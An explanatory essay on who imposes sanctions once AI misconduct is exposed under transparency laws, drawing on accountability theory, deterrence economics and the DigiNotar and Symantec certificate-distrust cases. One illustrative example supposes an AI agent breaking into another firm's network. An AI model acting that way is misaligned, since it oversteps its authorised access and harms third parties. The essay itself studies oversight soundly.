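# Who acts when AI misconduct is exposed: the sanctions behind transparency rules

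## What must happen between exposure and a consequence?

Transparency rules for artificial intelligence are disclosure regimes, meaning laws or schemes that require an organisation to publish or report facts about its own conduct, in this case how it builds and runs AI models. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of the datasets they used, and the European Union's AI Act requires a similar summary from providers of general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company will assess severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. Companies may also have to report incidents to a government office or give access to outside evaluators.

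Lawmakers who write transparency rules usually expect somebody to read what a company discloses, notice a broken promise or a dangerous event, and punish the company or at least make it change its behavior. Political scientists and economists studied that expectation long before AI companies published anything, mostly in governments and ordinary law enforcement, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

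Here, "AI misconduct" means one of two things. The first is a company breaking a law or one of its own published commitments, for instance by releasing a model without the tests that its safety framework promised. The second is a harmful act by an AI system for which the company is accountable, as when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) breaks into another firm's network. Evidence of the two tends to come from different sources. The evidence of a skipped test is in the company's own records, so outsiders learn of it from documents, evaluators or employees. The victim of a break-in may be the first to notice it but not know whose model was responsible, or whether a customer had told the model to do it.

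### From a rule to changed behaviour

Suppose a company has promised to test how much each new model could help someone make biological weapons, but skips the test for one model. Eight things must happen before the lapse changes anyone's behavior.

1. A rule exists. Here it is the company's promise, perhaps with a statute behind it.
2. Somebody outside the company observes the relevant facts: the documents released with the model contain no test results.
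3. Somebody attributes the lapse to a particular violator. The company may have licensed the model from another developer, or left the testing to a contractor.
4. Somebody with the standing to judge finds that the conduct broke the rule. The company will probably reply that an earlier test covered the new model too.
5. Some actor has a power to respond, such as a power to fine, to sue or to cancel a contract.
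6. That actor decides to use it.
7. The response costs the company something. That cost, imposed because of the violation, is the sanction.
8. The company, or a competitor watching it, behaves differently afterwards.

Transparency supplies the second link and part of the third. A published document can show that results are missing and whose name is on the model. But it cannot establish whether the omission was a breach, and it does not give anyone the power to respond or a reason to use it. The rule in the first link must also come from elsewhere, unless the violation is itself a failure to disclose.

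Even the second link is weaker than it looks, because the company writes the disclosure. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that nobody can learn by querying a model whether the people whose data trained it consented, or whether the developer correctly reported its data workers' pay. Consumers, workers or vendors who know that the published account is false may have to push for a check. Shen and colleagues describe an "enforcement gap" between disclosure requirements on paper and the means of ensuring that companies disclose accurately. They also find two other gaps: the required disclosures often do not fit lawmakers' goal, and accurate disclosures may still not change developers' practices.

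Responsibility can also be hard to attribute, because many people in any large organisation contribute to a decision. In *Accountability Keywords*, a review of the field's vocabulary, Fox (2022) recalls an older name for this, "the problem of many hands". After a disaster, leaders promise to hold those responsible to account, and then nobody can establish who they were. With AI, the contributors may also be spread across separate firms, with one training the model, another building a product on it, and a customer giving the instructions.

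In Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–1983), both the investigation and the punishment of official misconduct failed. *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?* ("What is accountability?"), political scientist Andreas Schedler's Spanish reworking of his 1999 essay, describes the case. An elaborate code of conduct required public officials to declare their assets regularly. A special bureau was supposed to verify the declarations and investigate corruption charges, but it never had enough staff or money to do so properly. A tribunal was supposed to punish violations, but it was never created because the national legislature did not pass the implementing law. Officials had nothing to fear, and bribery, embezzlement and vote-buying reached extreme levels. Public disgust helped bring about the military coup of 1983. More staff would have helped the bureau produce more findings, but there would still have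 been no tribunal to act on them.

### Answerability and enforcement

Schedler divides accountability into two parts. *Answerability* is the duty to inform others about one's conduct and to justify it. *Enforcement* is the capacity to punish those who violate their duties. He writes that exercises that expose wrongdoing but impose no punishment strike people as toothless. His example is a policeman who kills an unarmed prisoner and walks free. Neither a newspaper report on the killing nor an ombudsman's recommendation that the authorities arrest him satisfies the principle of accountability.

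Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, reaches a similar conclusion in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, meaning a specific person or body such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In his view, transparency alone is not accountability, because information released to the public is not necessarily scrutinised by any specific forum. An AI company that posts a safety framework on its website may still not have to explain its conduct to anyone.

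Bovens distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information by the possibility of a sanction, which the forum need not actually impose. The power to impose it can also lie with someone other than the forum. Ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements that they usually cannot enforce, so parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. This arrangement can work well, and Bovens grants that ombudsmen without formal powers are often effective in securing redress. But it depends on more people, any of whom may decide to do nothing.

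Fox, a political scientist at American University, separates soft accountability, which stops at answerability, from hard accountability, which adds tangible consequences such as sanctions, compensation or remedy. Answerability and consequences can each occur without the other. Richard Nixon lost the American presidency over Watergate, which was a tangible sanction, but he avoided a trial and so never had to answer for his conduct. Fox also warns that some penalties are so weak that they end up legitimating the offence, and he suggests calling them "accountability-washing". A company that faces only a trivial fine, for example, can pay it and carry on as before.

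Not everyone agrees that punishment is essential. Schedler himself allows that a real case of accountability may lack one of its elements. The truth commissions of Chile and South Africa could do little more to perpetrators than publish what they had done. He credits them with valuable work in clarifying the past, though he doubts that truth without punishment can quiet demands for justice. *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) reviewed 35 cases for the Global Partnership for Social Accountability (GPSA), a World Bank programme that supports citizens in monitoring public services. It found many theoretical claims that sanctions are the key to change but little evidence for them, and it disputes the view that success requires harder sanctions.

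The review behind that finding identified five mechanisms of change: punishment, the threat of formal punishment, the same threat from public oversight agencies, lawsuits or legal investigations, and "naming and shaming" by civil society or the media. In all but the last, somebody had formal power to act on what was exposed. The cases therefore suggest that penalties need not be severe or frequent, as Bovens also holds, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody needs to be able to respond. The finding may also apply less well to companies, which may save a good deal of money by a violation, whereas a public official may have little to gain from one.

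### The deterrence condition

How much a company stands to gain is where economists begin. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. His formula for the expected utility of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the money gained, f the fine, p the probability of detection and conviction, and U the function that turns money into utility. For a company that cares only about the expected sum of money, U drops out and the right-hand side shrinks to Y − pf. The offence pays while Y is larger than pf. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, puts the same product into dollars: a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100.

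Becker's p runs detection and conviction together. That is reasonable for burglary, where the state that detects the crime also prosecutes it. A disclosure regime pulls the two apart, because the people who see the violation are often not the people who can do anything about it. The probability then has to be split, and the threat of a sanction deters a violation when

(chance of exposure) × (chance that someone acts once it is exposed) × (size of sanction) > gain from the violation.

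Suppose that the invented company saves $2 million by skipping its test, and that the sanction, if anyone imposes it, costs $10 million.

| Chance of exposure | Chance that someone acts | Expected sanction | Does it exceed the $2 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | $0 | No |
| 90% | 0% | $0 | No |
| 10% | 50% | $0.5 million | No |
| 90% | 50% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 10% | 100% | $1 million | No |

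Between the first row and the second, exposure rises from 10% to 90%, but deterrence stays at zero because no one acts. Neither a $10 billion fine nor repeated offences would change that. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. This approaches 1 as n grows if p is positive, but remains at zero if p is zero. The last row provides the strongest argument for transparency. With only a 10% chance of exposure, the company still comes out a million dollars ahead even if every exposure brings a response. At 90% exposure, a response in about 22% of cases is enough to remove the profit.

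A legislator could leave the probabilities in the formula alone and raise the fine at almost no cost, but Stigler objects that penalties must also discourage the step from a small offence to a large one. A thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000, and a company that faces ruin for a late report has little reason to avoid worse violations. Becker notes a common opinion among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained it.

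The condition is a simplification, because companies also break rules through carelessness, without calculating anything. The zero in the second column is also a strong assumption, since it means that no regulator sues, no customer leaves and no engineer resigns. When several actors may respond, the company's expected losses from each add up, so several unreliable responses can together pose a real threat.

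### Who might act

Stigler observed that laws are enforced "not by 'society,' but by an agency instructed to that task", and that the agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. Its budget also rules out complete enforcement. *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* (Waldrauch, 1998) summarises a fuller test, which the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell proposed at a Vienna conference in 1997 for state bodies that check other state bodies. They must have the legal power to act, and they must also be "factually willing and able" to do so. O'Donnell did not expect any agency to manage alone, and wanted a network of them with the courts at its centre.

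Several groups can impose consequences for AI misconduct once it is exposed. Regulators can investigate and fine companies as far as statutes allow, and the penalties in the new AI laws vary considerably. Courts can award damages or order a company to stop, once someone with standing brings a case. Gatekeepers, such as cloud providers and app stores, are private or public bodies that can cut a company off from users, customers, computing power or a market. Customers can cancel contracts, unless they depend on the product. Investors can withhold money, though they may have profited from the violation. Employees can refuse the work, resign or report what they know, usually at some risk to their careers.

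Web security is a clear example of the difference between seeing misconduct and acting on it. Browsers use digital certificates to check that a website is what it claims to be, and public logs record the certificates that organisations issue. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, notes that the logs have no built-in punishment. Anyone can monitor them, but in effect only browser makers can punish an offender, by refusing to accept its certificates.

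## How do public logs expose a bad certificate, and who can punish it?

When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the browser has to encrypt what the customer types and confirm that it is connected to the bank, since an impostor can encrypt traffic too. The website therefore presents a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's common rulebook, defines a certificate as an electronic document that uses a digital signature to tie a public key to an identity. Only the website's operator should hold the matching private key. The website's server uses the private key to sign part of the exchange, and the browser checks that signature against the public key. An impostor who has copied the certificate but not the private key fails the check.

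An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate itself. Before signing, the CA must check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to place a random value on the website. The simplest kind of certificate is therefore evidence only that its holder controlled a domain name when the CA checked, not that the holder is honest or is a bank.

The browser's maker supplies a root store, a list of the CAs that the browser trusts. A CA usually signs website certificates through one or more intermediate certificates, so the browser follows the signatures upward until it reaches a root certificate on the list. If it finds none, it warns the user. Google maintains a root store for Chrome, and Mozilla maintains one for Firefox. Mozilla notes that other companies also use its root store in their products.

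This design is weak because browsers accept a chain to any root on the list. Some CAs hold certificates that restrict them to particular domain names, but most can vouch for any website. An attacker who wants to impersonate the bank can therefore target the most careless CA on the list instead of the bank's own, as hackers did with the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011. A domain's owner can publish a record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for it, and the Baseline Requirements have obliged CAs to check such records since September 2017. But the record offers little protection against a CA that hackers control, because the CA itself does the checking.

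### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public certificate logs. It lets a domain's real owner find out about a bad certificate, but it does not prevent a certificate authority (CA) from issuing one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) sets out the procedure. Working logs run other versions of the protocol but use the same kind of data structure.

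The CA first drafts the certificate and sends the draft, known as a precertificate, to a log. It also sends the certificates above the draft in the chain, which tie the entry to the issuing CA. The log accepts only chains that end in a root it recognises, because otherwise anyone could flood it with junk. Since June 15, 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to log the precertificate before issuing the certificate.

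In return, the CA receives a signed certificate timestamp, a kind of receipt that commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the public log within a set time. If the certificate never appears there, the receipt is evidence against the operator. The CA normally includes the receipts in the finished certificate, so every browser that visits the site gets them.

The log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure made of hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string. Laurie and colleagues use an example with seven certificates, here numbered 0 to 6:

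```
             root
           /       \
       k               l
     /   \           /   \
   g       h       i       j
  / \     / \     / \      |
 a   b   c   d   e   f     |
 0   1   2   3   4   5     6
```

Each letter is a hash. Certificate 0 gives *a*, certificate 1 gives *b*, and hashing *a* and *b* together gives *g*. Certificate 6 has no neighbour, so its hash, *j*, joins the tree one level up. At the top is a single root hash, which the log's operator signs and publishes. (This root has nothing to do with the root certificates in a browser's root store.)

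Suppose someone wants proof that certificate 3 is in the log. The log's server supplies just three hashes: *c*, *g* and *l*. The person checking already has the certificate and can work out the rest:

- hash(certificate 3) = *d*
- hash(*c*, *d*) = *h*
- hash(*g*, *h*) = *k*
- hash(*k*, *l*) = root

If the result matches the signed root hash, certificate 3 is in the tree. The operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash to fake a proof for a missing certificate. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 30 hashes for a billion certificates.

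A similar calculation shows whether the log is append-only, meaning that the operator has not deleted or altered old entries. When the log held only the first four certificates, its root hash was *k*. Anyone who kept *k* can ask for *l*, hash the two together and compare the result with the current root. If the operator had deleted or altered certificate 3, the two would not match.

This arithmetic cannot tell a good certificate from a bad one, so CT depends on monitors, people or services that download new entries and look for certificates that the domain's owner did not order. Hardly anyone but the bank knows which certificates it asked for. But *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency systems (Hicks, 2023), notes that monitors cannot be sure they have fetched every certificate, so a fraudulent one may sit in a log unnoticed.

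CAs take part because browsers reject certificates that arrive without receipts. When receipts are built into the certificate, Google's *Certificate Transparency* policy requires them from at least two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days, and at least three if it lasts longer. At least two different operators must run those logs, so a dishonest CA cannot rely on the help of just one. Mozilla has enforced CT in desktop Firefox since version 135. A certificate that a CA leaves out of the logs does not work in Chrome, whereas an AI company can leave an embarrassing test out of its published report and still sell the model.

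Browsers could check certificates more thoroughly than they do. Most look at the receipts but do not request an inclusion proof from the log because, as Hicks explains, the request would reveal which website the user was visiting. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the tree to different people. Laurie and colleagues accept that users therefore still have to trust each log as a third party.

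### Where the log stops

Suppose the bank's monitor finds a certificate that the bank never ordered. Laurie and colleagues write that how the bank should respond is "beyond the scope" of the protocol, but they mention two existing options: the bank can work with the CA to revoke the certificate, or with the maintainers of root stores to remove the CA.

Revocation cancels a single certificate. According to Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident*, a CA must revoke a misissued certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the problem. Misissuance means issuing a certificate in breach of any applicable rule, so it covers a harmless formatting error as well as a certificate for an impostor. The bank cannot enforce the revocation deadline, and if it was never the CA's customer, it cannot even threaten to take its business elsewhere.

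That leaves the browser makers to punish a CA. Hicks describes accountability for CAs as a decision process inside those companies that depends on who holds power around the system and isn't determined by code. Rejecting a CA protects the browser's users from then on, but CT provides no compensation for people already harmed by the false certificates.

The logs provide observation and attribution, two of the eight things that must happen before a violation changes anyone's behaviour. Browser makers provide most of the others through their root programmes, the rules and procedures they use to decide which CAs to trust.

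### What a root programme demands

Most of the rules come from the Baseline Requirements, written by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of CAs and makers of browsers and similar software. Its members change the rules by ballot. In *Voting Period Begins*, Gable (2026) proposed one such change on behalf of the free CA Let's Encrypt, with endorsements from the CAs of Google and Amazon and from the Swiss company SwissSign. The Forum cannot compel compliance. According to its own rulebook, the requirements are not mandatory for CAs until software suppliers adopt and enforce them. Google and Mozilla have done so in their root programmes and add stricter rules of their own.

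Both programmes also require an outside audit at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered. If an audit falls short, Mozilla can make the CA pay for a new one, from a different auditor if necessary. Even when an audit is done properly, the standard report generally gives only a limited view of the CA's controls and how the auditor tested them, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). For audit periods that start on or after July 1, 2027, CAs that issue website certificates will have to obtain a detailed report on those tests and their results. The report can stay confidential, but Mozilla must be able to get it within 30 days of asking.

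CAs must report their own failures between audits. Several root store operators share the Common CA Database (CCADB) and a procedure for handling incidents. Under CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026), an incident includes any breach of the browsers' rules, the Forum's rules or the CA's own published policies. The CA must respond within 72 hours of learning of the incident, normally in public, and must post a full account of the causes within 14 days of that first disclosure. Anyone with credible evidence can file a report against a CA, which must reply to questions within seven days.

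This is answerability in Schedler's sense, with deadlines. Missing a deadline is also an incident. In January 2026, songxinlei, a representative of one Chinese CA, filed a public report (*CFCA*) because the CA had completed an earlier report 14 days late. Such reports are routine, and CCADB advises that their number matters less than their quality. Mozilla bases its confidence in a CA partly on how quickly and how well it responds. But a CA that repeatedly delays revocation without good reason faces sanctions up to removal from the root store.

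### The update that removes trust

Mozilla reserves the right to disable or remove a CA's certificate "at any time and for any reason". Google decides "at its sole discretion", and requires that a CA's value to Chrome's users exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. Under that test, Google does not have to prove that a CA has harmed anyone, or even that it has broken a rule. In March 2025, for example, Google (2025) was preparing to remove roots that hardly anyone used, saying they no longer offered enough value to justify the risk.

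To distrust a CA, the browser maker changes the root store and distributes the new version to users' devices. Deleting a root at once would break every website that relied on it, so Google normally sets a cut-off date instead. Under Google's policy, Chrome keeps accepting certificates from before the cut-off until they expire, and rejects later ones. CT helps make this sanction precise because Chrome uses the timestamps from the logs, so a CA cannot escape by backdating a new certificate.

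In 2026, Google used a cut-off against the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional over a technical breach. Some certificates under the company's root broke Google's rule that everything under a root should serve only to authenticate websites. Firmaprofesional (2026) reported that Google notified it on July 10 of a cut-off on September 30, 82 days later. The company decided not to seek an exemption and said it would ask browser makers to remove the root.

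Google did not need a court order for any of this. Mozilla's policy lets a CA appeal a decision, but only to a committee of the Firefox project, whose decision is final. Mozilla also loses no income from a CA it removes, because it charges no fees for inclusion. The main expense is the staff time spent investigating the CA and discussing its conduct.

The sanction also needs no cooperation from the CA. A regulator has to collect a fine, perhaps after years of appeals, whereas an updated browser applies the new list each time it checks a certificate. The sanction has some gaps, since users and employers can choose to trust a CA in their own settings, and Apple's policies prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's root store, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. But few businesses would pay for a certificate that triggers warnings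 in even one major browser.

Websites that relied on the CA can switch to a competitor or to Let's Encrypt, which is free. They already have to replace their certificates regularly. The CA/Browser Forum has limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029. From March 2027, Google will require the CAs in its root store to support automatic issuance and renewal. Both changes should make switching CAs easier and therefore a removal less disruptive.

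### Features that make the lever work

Nine features account for most of the lever's force:

1. Hiding the evidence defeats the purpose of the violation. An unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker if the victim's browser rejects it.
2. The evidence points to the violator. A certificate carries a chain of signatures that leads to a particular CA, which remains responsible even if it let another company issue certificates under its root.
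3. Somebody with a stake is watching. Domain owners have their own reasons to look for false certificates, and a public place to report them.
4. Detailed written rules exist in advance. Many breaches are visible in the certificate itself, which leaves less room to argue about whether one occurred.
5. The violator must explain itself in public, by a deadline, to people who understand the subject.
6. An identifiable actor can impose the sanction on its own authority. Each browser maker controls its own root store and can act without waiting for the others.
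7. That actor has a reason to use its power. A bad certificate endangers the browser maker's own users, while the CA brings it little that it would miss.
8. The sanction removes something that the violator needs and cannot easily replace. A CA that sells website certificates has little to offer once browsers reject them.
9. The response can be limited. Browser makers can demand an extra audit or a repair plan, or set a cut-off date, and the CA's customers have somewhere else to go. They do not have to choose between ignoring a violation and breaking thousands of websites.

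Browser makers can punish a certificate authority without the logs. They rejected DigiNotar's certificates in 2011, before Certificate Transparency (CT) was in use. CT later made bad certificates more likely to be exposed, but browser makers already had the power to act.

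## How did browsers remove DigiNotar and Symantec?

In 2011, browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, less than a week after a false certificate for Google was discovered. In 2017, they decided to stop trusting Symantec, one of the world's largest certificate authorities, but Chrome did not begin the last stage of the removal until October 2018. Both companies had issued certificates for websites whose owners had not requested them, and both had been slow to disclose problems they knew about.

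### DigiNotar: a break-in that nobody announced

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries, and by 2011 it belonged to the security company VASCO. Website certificates were a small part of its business. VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011) puts revenue from them at less than €100,000 for the first half of 2011. DigiNotar also sold certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and was one of several suppliers to PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. Browsers nevertheless accepted its certificates for any website.

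The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then for the interior ministry as well. *Black Tulip*, the firm's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first intrusion to June 17, 2011, when someone got into DigiNotar's public web servers. By July 1 the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the certificate authority (CA) servers. The room housing these servers was protected by a hand scanner and a PIN code, but administrators could also reach the servers over the network. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), says that one user name and one weak password gave access to all the CA servers. The intruder first tried to create certificates on July 2 and succeeded on July 10.

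DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it was running again on July 19, it showed a mismatch, and staff found 128 false certificates. They revoked these at once, another 129 on July 21 and 75 more on July 27. On July 28 they found that somebody in Iran had checked the validity of a false certificate. DigiNotar hired an outside security firm. By the end of the month its employees believed they had contained the incident, but they had not told Mozilla or the Dutch government.

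DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates in July but missed others. Fox-IT eventually identified 531 in all, and could not promise that its list was complete because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers that the intruder controlled. One of the missed certificates covered all of Google's subdomains, and its serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. When a browser checked a serial number that DigiNotar's server did not recognise, the server normally returned "good". On September 1, Fox-IT had this changed so that unknown certificates counted as revoked.

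### The warning on a Gmail user's screen

Use of the false Google certificate began to rise quickly on August 4. The attackers placed themselves between Google and people in Iran, probably by corrupting the records that direct browsers to the right server. They could intercept email, passwords and the cookies that keep a user logged in. Hoogstraaten and colleagues used DigiNotar's log of validity checks to count 298,140 affected IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A sample of the others consisted mainly of proxies and similar services that hide a user's location. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

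Google had no CT logs to search yet, but Chrome accepted certificates for Google's sites from only a few CAs, a technique called pinning. DigiNotar was not one of them, so Chrome warned a Gmail user in Iran, who posted the warning on a Google support forum on August 28. Pinning protected Google's sites, but the intruder had also made false certificates for Facebook, Skype, the CIA and others.

The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar on August 29. The company revoked the Google certificate that evening. Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from its trust list the same day, and Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) said that Google planned to disable DigiNotar in Chrome while investigations continued.

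Mozilla removed DigiNotar the same week and said the removal was permanent. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody could say how many existed. Attackers were already using them. Earlier that year, the CA Comodo had also issued false certificates after a break-in, and Fox-IT found the same intruder's signature at both companies. But Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it at once, so Mozilla blocked only those certificates.

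One reader objected in the comments that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner", without due process and at the expense of DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He regretted the harm to those customers but saw no alternative, since Mozilla did not know enough to block only the false certificates.

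### The Dutch government steps in

DigiNotar issued certificates for the Dutch government under a root that belonged to the state. GOVCERT told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued these certificates separately and that the intruder had not compromised them. VASCO said on August 30 that the attack had left the government business "completely unaffected". Mozilla exempted the government certificates from its first update at the government's request.

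By September 2, Fox-IT had evidence that the intruder had broken into the server that issued the government certificates. At about one o'clock the next morning, interior minister Piet Hein Donner announced in a special television broadcast the loss of trust in DigiNotar. Mozilla withdrew the exemption that same week, and Google decided to reject every CA that DigiNotar operated. Fox-IT never proved that the intruder had made a false government certificate, but could not rule it out.

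Mozilla also had to strengthen its first fix. If another CA had signed one of DigiNotar's certificates, a browser could still find a path to a trusted root after DigiNotar's root was removed. *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes how Mozilla addressed this by listing the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted. The updated Firefox came out on September 6.

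Microsoft was preparing a similar block for Windows, but Forstrom (2011) wrote in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* that the company would delay the update in the Netherlands by a week. The Dutch government had explicitly requested the delay to allow time to replace certificates. Dutch customers who wanted the protection sooner could install the update themselves.

The main difficulty was with government computers that exchanged data automatically. CIO reported that the vehicle registration authority could switch certificates only if every organisation connected to it, including the police and insurers, switched at the same moment. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, and the tax administration was among the agencies that used a log-in system secured by them. Ministers reported disruptions in several sectors but no major loss of control. According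 to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011), the newspaper NRC reported that most government websites had come close to a blackout.

The government also took over DigiNotar's operations. Nico van Eijk, a Dutch professor of information law, argued in Computers & Law (2013) that the takeover and the talks with Microsoft lacked a proper legal basis. He also pointed out that the delay let potentially compromised transactions between citizens and the state continue.

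OPTA, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, had legal power to act against DigiNotar, but only over certificates for electronic signatures. The law hardly regulated the website certificates that had started the affair. OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on September 14, more than two weeks after Microsoft removed DigiNotar's roots. DigiNotar, notaries and bailiffs challenged the decision in court and lost.

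| Date in 2011 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 17 | An intruder enters DigiNotar's web servers | – |
| July 10 | The intruder issues the first false certificate | 23 |
| July 19 | DigiNotar finds false certificates but does not tell browser makers | 9 |
| August 28 | A user in Iran posts Chrome's warning | 40 |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate; Microsoft removes two roots | 1 |
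| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its trust; Google rejects all DigiNotar CAs | 5 |
| September 14 | OPTA ends DigiNotar's registration | 11 |
| September 20 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt | 6 |

DigiNotar went bankrupt 23 days after the forum post. VASCO had predicted on August 30 that the breach would have minimal impact. It later expected to lose between $3.3 million and $4.8 million, according to the Daily Herald's *VASCO expects up to $4.8 mil in losses from DigiNotar bankruptcy* (2011). The browsers probably did not cause the bankruptcy alone, because website certificates brought in little money and DigiNotar's other business depended heavily on the Dutch state's trust and on its registration with OPTA.

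### Symantec: test certificates in the public logs

Symantec was an American security company that had bought some of the oldest CAs and sold certificates under names such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2015, its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates.

That September, an unauthorised certificate for google.com turned up in the CT logs. Chrome had recently begun to require logging for extended validation certificates, for which a CA also verifies the applicant's organisation. Symantec said its own staff had made the certificate for internal testing and nobody had been at risk, according to SecurityWeek. After what it called an exhaustive review, the company reported 23 such test certificates, issued without the domain owners' knowledge.

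Google's staff searched the logs themselves and found several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work", according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). They sent the evidence to the operators of other root stores on October 6. Six days later, Symantec announced that it had found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains. It had also issued more than 2,400 test certificates for unregistered domains. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* notes, partly in Symantec's defence, that the industry's rules had allowed such certificates until April 2014, but Symantec kept issuing them after the rule changed.

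Google kept Symantec at this point but required it to log all its certificates from June 1, 2016, not only those with extended validation. Symantec kept its customers, but outsiders could now see much more of what it issued. The June 2016 date later determined which Symantec certificates Chrome rejected first.

### From 127 certificates to 30,000

On January 19, 2017, a post on Mozilla's public security list drew attention to another series of questionable Symantec certificates. Google's Chrome team began questioning Symantec, which first reported 127 certificates. The number grew with each set of answers. By March 23, when Google engineer Ryan Sleevi proposed a response on Chromium's public list, it had reached at least 30,000, issued over several years. Markham (2017) later forwarded Sleevi's message and Google's final plan to Mozilla's list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

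Sleevi's main complaint was that Symantec had not properly supervised at least four outside organisations that it had allowed to issue certificates through its systems. When Symantec received evidence that these organisations were falling short, it did not disclose this promptly. Sleevi wrote that the problems were "trivially identifiable" from information that was public or that Symantec had shared. He did not report any attack that used the certificates.

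Symantec publicly accused Google of exaggerating, saying that it had misissued 127 certificates, not 30,000, and that they had harmed no one. Google had counted every certificate that Symantec's partners issued without adequate oversight, because it no longer trusted the checks behind them, while Symantec counted only those it accepted as faulty.

Google first proposed that Chrome accept new Symantec certificates only if they were valid for nine months or less. Chrome would also gradually reject existing certificates, starting with those that had the longest lifetimes, until Chrome 64 accepted none valid for more than nine months. For at least a year, it would stop displaying the verified names of organisations that used Symantec certificates.

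Sleevi also explained why Google did not want to reject everything at once. Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks, although he thought this overstated the likely disruption because busy websites weighed heavily in the figure. Some websites needed Symantec's old roots because older devices recognised few others. Website owners would have to find a new CA quickly, and users who saw warnings everywhere might learn to ignore them. If only one browser acted, people would tend to blame it for the errors.

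### Four months of negotiation

Google usually decided such cases internally, but for Symantec it invited comments on the Chromium mailing list. Mozilla discussed the case on its own list. Google was still weighing the options in May and announced a final plan on July 27, 126 days after the first proposal.

Most of the remaining disagreement was over when to stop trusting the oldest certificates, those issued before June 1, 2016, when Symantec did not yet have to log everything. Google first aimed for August 2017, and Gervase Markham of Mozilla proposed December 1. Google considered October but thought it left websites too little time. It rejected December because many companies freeze system changes at the end of the year, and it worried that testing for a January release would run into the same freeze. It settled on April 17, 2018.

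Mozilla could have chosen an earlier date, but Firefox would then have been the first browser to show errors on many websites. Markham asked the list for opinions and said Mozilla would otherwise accept Google's date. He wanted an answer by July 31 because Symantec had asked for firm dates so it could prepare. In October, Mozilla scheduled Firefox to start rejecting the oldest certificates in May 2018.

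The plan also let Symantec stay in the business by having an independent company issue certificates on its behalf while it rebuilt its systems to meet industry standards. Symantec chose the American CA DigiCert, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business instead of rebuilding. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) told website owners that they could get replacements from DigiCert or any other CA that Chrome trusted.

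### Phased distrust in Chrome 65, 66 and 70

Phased distrust means that a browser stops accepting a CA's certificates in groups, on dates it has announced. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes three stages:

1. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after December 1, 2017. This ended new sales from those systems.
2. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, rejected certificates from before June 1, 2016, which Google considered the most dangerous.
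3. Chrome 70, due in October 2018, rejected all the rest.

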